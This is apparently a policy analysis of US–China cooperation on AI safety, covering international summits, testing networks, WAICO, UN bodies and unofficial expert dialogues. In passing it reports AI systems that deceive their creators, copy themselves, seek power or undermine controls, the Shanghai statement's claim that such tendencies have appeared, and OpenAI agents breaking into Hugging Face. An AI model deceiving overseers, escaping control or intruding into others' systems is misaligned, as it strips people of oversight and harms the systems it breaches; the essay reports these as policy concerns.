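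South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU met by video and signed a declaration, again without China. China took part in the ministers' meeting the following day, where 27 countries, including the United States, and the EU signed a pledge to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or that could evade human oversight. China did not sign, and Beijing never explained its decision in any detail.

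Companies made the firmest promises at the Seoul summit. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google and Zhipu AI of Beijing, agreed to publish risk frameworks and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. The commitments carry no penalties, but they go further than any text the Chinese government has signed at an AI summit.

France dropped "Safety" from the title of its summit in February 2025. China sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, who ranked well above the official it had sent to Bletchley, and joined about 60 signatories of a statement calling for open, inclusive and sustainable AI. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and the United States refused to sign. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the statement did not deal properly with national security.

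The New Delhi summit in February 2026 produced an equally general declaration. More than 80 countries endorsed it, including China and the United States. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the United States completely rejected global governance of AI, but it could still endorse the declaration because the projects in it are voluntary.

China's place at the summits became more secure as the hosts asked less of participants. That change would suit a government that wants to appear responsible, but Beijing did not cause it. France and India chose the themes for their own summits, and Washington turned against international safety rules after Trump took office.

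### Where governments test models together

In November 2024 nine countries and the EU set up an international network of AI safety institutes at a meeting in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

The members compare testing methods and run the same tests on the same models. In an exercise led by Japan and Singapore and published in 2025, testers tried two open-weight models in ten languages to see whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in other languages. One of the languages was Mandarin, though no institute from mainland China took part. Testers learn from such exercises how much a score depends on the translation, the settings or the person grading the answers. Officials need to know this before they can agree that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

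China is not a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network grew out of the Seoul leaders' meeting, which China did not attend, and China had no safety institute when the network first met in November 2024. The lack of an institute can't have been decisive, though, since Kenya joined without one and Australia announced its own only a year later. The founders were the United States and its allies or partners, and they had reasons to be careful about including China, because tests of whether AI models can help with hacking or biological weapons are themselves sensitive.

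Those reasons apply much less to the network's joint exercises, which have used open-weight models and tested fairly harmless capabilities such as general knowledge and translation. A Chinese laboratory could have taken part without seeing a secret test or a closed model.

The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. CnAISDA launched three months after the network. No Chinese body is known to have joined or been invited, and it is not known whether one has asked to join.

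### The San Francisco declaration

The United States and nine partners also signed the Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the partners as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. The State Department said at the launch that it did not mean to isolate any country.

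The signatories promise to act together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. They also want to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that support it. According to ET Net's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026), the protected items are those that would give a hostile party a real military or intelligence advantage.

The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* names the subjects of five planned working groups:

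- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and hubs for supply chain security
- "SI security and resilience"

Only the last could cover AI safety. ET Net's Chinese version uses the word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", but the rest of the declaration deals with thieves, smugglers and saboteurs, which points to security. The published descriptions don't mention testing models or keeping agents under control.

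*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the declaration's ten signatory governments of blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security. The declaration is good evidence that Washington is building technology partnerships without China, but weaker evidence that China is shut out of safety talks, because the signatories did not set out to hold any.

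The declaration could still make those talks harder. Six of the network's ten members signed it, and *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow. If the same officials come to handle both testing models and protecting technology from China, they will find it awkward to invite a Chinese tester.

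### WAICO, the organisation China built

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative setting out Beijing's principles on sovereignty and equal access. An action plan followed in July 2025, when China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The initiative and the plan both call for a system to test and assess AI risks, and the plan also calls for sharing information about threats. China has therefore asked in writing for some of the technical cooperation that critics say it avoids. Neither document specifies who would do the testing or which models they could access.

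Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian states among the founders. No member of the G7 or the EU signed.

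In the last two days of July, eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By November, 38 countries had signed.

WAICO's planned work is mostly about access to AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a body that links communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Promoting safe and trustworthy AI is one of WAICO's objectives, but testing frontier models is not among the listed functions. The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για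 νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

The offer meets a real need. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), published in Economic Daily, another Chinese state newspaper, argues that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries have far too little say. The founding membership of the safety institutes' network supports this complaint, as it included only one African country, Kenya, and none from Latin America. Indonesia and Brazil, both WAICO founders, also need American licences for advanced chips under Washington's November rule, so they have their own reasons to want another source of technology.

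At the end of 2026 WAICO had been formally agreed but was largely not operating. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first member to do so. Three days later the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would keep working to get the organisation running and would focus on practical help for the Global South, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). He did not give an opening date or a budget, or name a director.

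Russia accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement took effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it and may have confused the two. At a meeting in Beijing that Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes as WAICO's first summit, Iran's representatives proposed an ethics department, asked for affordable access to computing power and models, and condemned American and Israeli military use of AI. If that agenda is typical, members will discuss many other issues before they turn to testing frontier models.

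Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Beijing risked little by making the offer, because nobody expected Trump to accept. The invitation lets Chinese officials say that their organisation is open to Americans while Pax Silica excludes China.

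The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority, so Western readers should not dismiss it as theatre. If dozens of governments train their officials on Chinese courses and adopt Chinese technical standards, they will probably buy Chinese systems too. The safety of those systems would then depend on Chinese standards, so foreign safety experts have reason to want a voice in WAICO even if they doubt Beijing's motives.

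### What the UN offers Beijing

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States drafted the first, on safe and trustworthy systems, and China drafted the second, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Each government supported the other's text.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. The United States, which had earlier supported the panel, voted against, as did Paraguay. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

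China and the United States each have two members on the panel, the most any country may have. The Chinese members are Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. All members serve in a personal capacity. They review existing research and publish a yearly summary that may inform policy but not prescribe it, and they may not deal with military AI.

The Global Dialogue is open to every UN member state. The General Assembly planned the first one for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, each lasting no more than two days and ending with a summary by the chairs. If each of the 193 members spoke for five minutes, the speeches would take 16 hours, or about all the meeting time available in two days.

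This arrangement suits Beijing. China has allies among the developing countries, each of which has a vote, and the texts are too general to require anyone to open a laboratory to foreigners. Nobody can exclude China either, in the way that Sunak did on the second day of the Bletchley summit.

The UN's broad membership limits how technical its talks can be. Members of a small network can show each other an unpublished test of a model's hacking ability because they trust each other to keep it private, but a government that presented the same test at the UN would reveal it to every other government. The scientific panel can explain what researchers already know about loss of control, but it has no right to examine a company's unreleased model or its record of failures.

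### The military AI summits

Governments discuss military AI at a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first one, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use.

In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". China attended but did not endorse it. In February 2026, at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of principles. For the first time, neither the United States nor China signed.

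The 2024 blueprint said that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, but two months later Xi agreed to almost the same principle with Biden. The blueprint contained much else that Chinese officers may have disliked, so this doesn't prove that the format made the difference. But it is some evidence against the view that Beijing accepts more in large forums than in bilateral talks. An agreement with Washington also confirms China as an equal of the United States, which a place on a list of 60 countries does not.

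### Trump's speech to APEC

On 19 November 2026, a few hours before he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed very careful management.

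Trump and Xi were closer in practice than the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests. Xi had told APEC leaders the day before that they should deepen cooperation on AI, but Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* notes that he gave no details. Trump went into a meeting that same day with AI risks on its agenda. He objected to rules made by many governments but left room for arrangements between two.

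His government does accept some international coordination. Four days earlier, it had signed the San Francisco declaration, which calls for ten countries to coordinate against smuggling and theft. The United States evidently accepts shared duties that protect American technology and refuses those that might restrain American developers. This makes China's offer at the UN easier to make, because Beijing can support global rules knowing that the United States will block them.

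Other governments are impatient with both powers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk" and that countries should already have developed international frameworks.

### Shut out, or staying out?

| Forum | Was China able to take part? | What the forum asked for | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley 2023, declaration | Yes | Cooperation on understanding risks | Signed |
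| Bletchley 2023, second day | No | Government help with testing models | No chance to sign |
| Seoul 2024, ministers | Yes | Work on shared risk thresholds | Did not sign |
| Network of safety institutes | No known invitation | Joint tests | Not a member |
| Paris 2025 | Yes | General principles | Signed |
| New Delhi 2026 | Yes | Voluntary projects | Signed |
| REAIM 2024 | Yes | Steps towards responsible military use | Did not endorse |
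| UN panel and dialogue | Yes | A review of research, and discussion | Supports both |
| WAICO | Founder | Common standards and training | Ratified first |

The claim that China is shut out is true of government testing of AI models. China was absent from the second day of the Bletchley summit, where the idea of such testing took shape, and from the network that now carries it out. Nobody offered China any duties in this work, so it could not accept or refuse them.

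Two cases support the claim that China objects to technical duties in general. China attended the Seoul ministers' meeting and REAIM in 2024, but at each it withheld its support from a text more specific than those it had signed before. The United States signed both texts, so Beijing could not cite an American refusal. But neither text was binding, and two cases are limited evidence. Beijing may also have objected to who drafted the texts, or to a particular sentence, rather than to technical duties.

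Since Trump returned to office, comparing China's signatures with those of the United States has become less useful. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, voted against the UN panel on AI and stayed out of the declaration on military AI in Spain. China signed the Paris statement and supports the UN panel. On signatures alone, China now looks more cooperative than the United States, although these texts would have changed little at Chinese AI labs.

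Beijing's own policy documents leave it some room to accept more cooperation. They call for testing and for sharing information about threats, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses British testing software. If another government offered a joint test, Chinese officials could not easily object that it was inconsistent with their policy.

The simplest test of China's complaint about closed groups would be for Britain, which coordinates the network, to invite the Shanghai laboratory to one exercise that uses published questions and an open-weight model. American export rules would allow this. If the United States or another member vetoed the invitation, the complaint would be right in the case that matters most for safety.

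If China were invited and sent a named team that ran the tests and shared its raw scores, that would show it will do technical work when it is allowed to take part. If it instead proposed moving the exercise to WAICO or the UN, without offering a testing plan of its own, that would suggest it cares more about who runs the forum. A lack of reply would be harder to interpret, because the laboratory might want to attend but still be waiting for a ministry to approve the trip.

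## Do unofficial talks reach governments?

Unofficial talks on AI often reach officials, because organisers invite them or brief them afterwards. It is much harder to show that the talks change what a government does. In the clearest published case, which concerns military contacts, American officials were using the talks to pass their own ideas to Beijing. For AI, most of the evidence comes from participants, who have reason to think their work mattered.

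### How an unofficial dialogue works

Think tanks and universities usually convene the meetings, often with foundation money. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have paid for the main dialogue on military AI, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Private mediators also arrange talks. In July and October 2023, the Shaikh Group, which works mostly on Middle East conflicts, brought staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere to Geneva to meet experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions.

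No published Chinese rule is known to specify who must approve a participant. The Financial Times article *US companies and Chinese experts engaged in secret diplomacy on AI safety* reports, citing someone present in Geneva, that White House, British and Chinese officials knew about the meetings. Officials may have known about the meetings without approving them, but the Chinese state can use its travel rules to stop people from going abroad.

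Many dialogues follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who joined several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, said people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus (*When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, NPR report on KPBS, 2026).

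Officials attend some of these meetings. On 25 August 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, held a track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing, where about 40 people, including Chinese officials, discussed AI among other subjects. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University said in Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) that the format conveys "feasible proposals" to decision-makers, but he gave no example.

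R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that unofficial talks appeal to governments because experts can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". This deniability also makes the talks' influence hard to prove, because a government that adopts an idea need not admit where it came from.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

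Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, convened the first of these dialogues in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, covers the first four meetings, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth.

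| Meeting | Some of the people involved | Main text |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Signed by Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang, Zeng Yi and Max Tegmark | A call for coordinated global action on AI safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Signed by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice, September 2024 | Signed by Bengio, Yao, Fu, Xue, former Irish president Mary Robinson and Sam Bowman of Anthropic | AI safety as a "global public good", with agreements for emergencies |
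| Shanghai, July 2025 | Attended by Hinton, Yao, Russell, Fu, Xue and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Measures against AI systems that deceive people and escape control |
| London, April 2026 | Signed by Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Beijing text went furthest in naming what developers should not build. Its 24 signatories, who included British government officials according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, wanted to prohibit AI systems that could do any of the following:

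- copy or improve themselves autonomously
- seek power
- help people build weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks
- deceive their creators

The next day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The organisers say the officials, whom they do not name, were enthusiastic. The Safe AI Forum held the meeting in collaboration with BAAI, which the US government later put on its Entity List.

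Some of these lines are easier to test than others. A laboratory can check whether a model copies itself to another server, but "seeking power" could describe many kinds of behaviour. In Shanghai the scientists asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also wanted developers to test advanced models thoroughly before release and monitor them afterwards. They warned that some systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. They then met senior Chinese officials again.

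The London meeting focused on human attackers. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with very limited resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and called for ways to share signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text.

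Their most demanding proposal was a legal compact that would require testing and a delayed release for any model with dangerous hacking abilities. They considered delays especially important for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall the weights after publishing them. Yao and Zhang signed the proposal even though such a rule would burden Chinese companies, many of which publish their weights.

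### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue deals with AI and national security. Brookings staff proposed it to Fu Ying after a session on AI at a forum in Beijing in July 2019. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes the first three rounds, held in Beijing, in Munich and, during the pandemic, online. Fu's co-author, John Allen, is a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua's security centre (Tsinghua CISS, 2026).

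The experts have discussed how military AI systems identify targets, what data developers train them on and whether using the systems complies with international law. They found early on that they lacked shared definitions, so they wrote a glossary and published it in August 2024. Officials could use such a glossary to avoid agreeing to terms that each side understands differently.

Xiao Qian, who has taken part from the start, believes the dialogue met its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding between the experts. At an event recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), she also said tension between the two countries had limited its progress.

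### Did experts produce the nuclear statement?

Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon policy chief who led the American team, said at the same event that the experts had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches. He was proud that Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in November 2024. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, went further, telling NPR that the presidents' agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the unofficial level.

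But the American government already held this position. Its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, published when Kahl ran Pentagon policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. So the idea didn't have to come from the experts, and American participants may have brought a government position into the dialogue.

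The talks could still have influenced Beijing's decision. Chinese experts had time to work out what the principle would commit China to, and could have told officials that it was safe to accept. No Chinese official has publicly described receiving such advice. Experts did discuss the idea before the presidents agreed on it, and some American participants believe this helped, but this doesn't establish that Xi would have refused without the talks.

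Sarah Beran, who was Biden's top China official at the National Security Council, gave KPBS a better-documented example. After Beijing cut off military talks in 2022, American officials used unofficial dialogues to float ideas about which topics new talks might cover and how senior the participants should be. They then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to resume the talks. Beran was describing what her own government did, so her account is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess about influence. But the ideas came from Washington, so her example shows that unofficial talks can carry messages between governments without showing that scientists can change a government's mind.

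### Red lines, emergencies and hackers

It is also unclear whether the scientists' own ideas influenced Chinese policy. In September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting, the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework included a warning that resembles the red lines on self-copying and seeking power. But researchers had written about self-copying AI for years, so the warning may have had another source. In the same month, Zhang, who co-founded the dialogues, said that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a "credible source of references" for policy (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024)). He did not say which Chinese policy he meant.

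Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing group Concordia AI, called for international consensus on the red lines at an official meeting, the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to the group. Ministers there agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but China did not sign.

The link between the Venice statement and the incident channel is weaker. The signatories proposed emergency agreements in September 2024, and the US and China agreed on a channel for incident warnings two years later. In between, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave both governments a reason to want warnings even if no officials had read the statement.

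In April 2026 the London signatories asked states to work together against hackers and terrorists using AI. In May Bessent announced a protocol to keep models away from non-state actors. The scientists and officials may simply have been reacting to the same news, because Anthropic revealed in April how good its Mythos model was at hacking.

### Research across the two countries

Concordia AI, a self-described social enterprise, does much to keep Chinese and Western researchers in touch. It publishes an English newsletter on Chinese AI safety and translates the views of Chinese experts. According to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, it had counted 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West by September 2026. Its database recorded 50 to 60 Chinese safety papers a month by mid-2026, up from a couple a month in 2023.

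Chinese researchers often build on foreign work. *Nathan Goes to China*, from the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes a research day in China where speakers credited studies by AISI and American groups such as METR and Redwood Research. One big Chinese technology company uses an AI agent to read and report on American safety discussions every day. Westerners seem to pay less attention to Chinese work, which is one reason Concordia's newsletter is useful.

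The largest joint text is the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that came out of a conference in April 2025. Singapore held a second conference on 18 and 19 May 2026, days after Trump left Beijing. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the new version of the Consensus. They included staff from Alibaba, Huawei, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. One of the three lead writers was from Concordia.

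The 2025 text covered assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse. Casper and Mindermann argue that countries can share much of this research without losing much competitive advantage. Their priorities include shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents, which overlaps with the planned warning channel.

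It is easier to agree on what to study than to study it together. The contributors took part as individuals, and the text is explicitly not a policy document. The list of contributors includes nobody from CAISI, the American government's testing centre, or from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. Export rules also make it hard for Americans to run unpublished tests with blacklisted Chinese partners. Joint experiments on the most capable closed models would need permission from companies and probably from both governments.

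### Selected guests or government advisers?

Sceptics say that Beijing decides which Chinese experts foreigners meet, and that those experts can't influence policy. The group of participants is small. At least eight of the 14 people on the Singapore Consensus steering committee had also taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and a ninth, Chris Meserole, helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. When the same people sign several statements, their agreement is weaker evidence of wider views in either country.

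Participants in unofficial talks may also be too hopeful about what governments can achieve. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked participants in unofficial AI talks and veterans of official US–China talks to rate 12 possible subjects for a government dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the veterans gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every subject.

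Ryan Hass of Brookings supports the unofficial talks, but his description of the official Geneva meeting in May 2024 gives sceptics another argument. He called the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides had not prepared and arrived with different expectations. Brookings and Tsinghua had by then been talking for more than four years. Even if their work was reaching the right officials, it had not given those officials a common agenda.

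Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* suggests that Chinese regulators still concentrate on controlling content, so they are unlikely to take up proposals about loss of control, while cooperation against hackers and biological attackers has better prospects. If so, the London statement was easier for Beijing to accept than the red lines.

Several Chinese participants have access to senior officials. Xue advises the State Council, and Fu, the former vice-minister, also chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. Being selected may help, because officials are more likely to listen to people they trust. But access doesn't prove influence. A trusted adviser may spend most of the time explaining Beijing's position to foreigners, and a former minister may not raise ideas that the government is likely to reject.

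Ideas from unofficial talks also need officials in Washington who are willing to hear them. Some participants told NPR that the Trump administration takes less interest in such talks than earlier administrations did. In September Beran, by then the incoming president of the National Committee on US–China Relations, said her organisation was considering how to build its next AI meeting around whatever Trump and Xi said together, which would mean the leaders were setting the agenda for the experts.

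### What would count as influence

Distinctive wording would be good evidence that unofficial talks reach governments. If the two governments defined an AI incident with a phrase found only in the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary, the phrase would probably have come from the glossary. General promises of human control are much weaker evidence, because they could have come from many other sources.

Testimony from a Chinese official would also help, especially from one who could say what Beijing had planned to do before it heard from the experts. For its article on the November dialogue, Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary account, spoke to leading participants in unofficial talks and to people on the Chinese negotiating side, so both groups are at least part of the same discussion. The names on China's next AI delegation might show whether participants in the unofficial talks also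 join the official ones.

The strongest evidence would be a decision that required Beijing to give something up. China would probably have accepted human control of nuclear weapons and cooperation against terrorists anyway. The London signatories also asked for legally required testing and, where necessary, delays before companies release models with dangerous hacking abilities. If China's planned AI law applied such a rule to open-weight models, and its drafters credited Yao or Zhang, sceptics would struggle to explain it. If Beijing adopts only the proposals that require it to give up nothing, the sceptics will have the stronger case.
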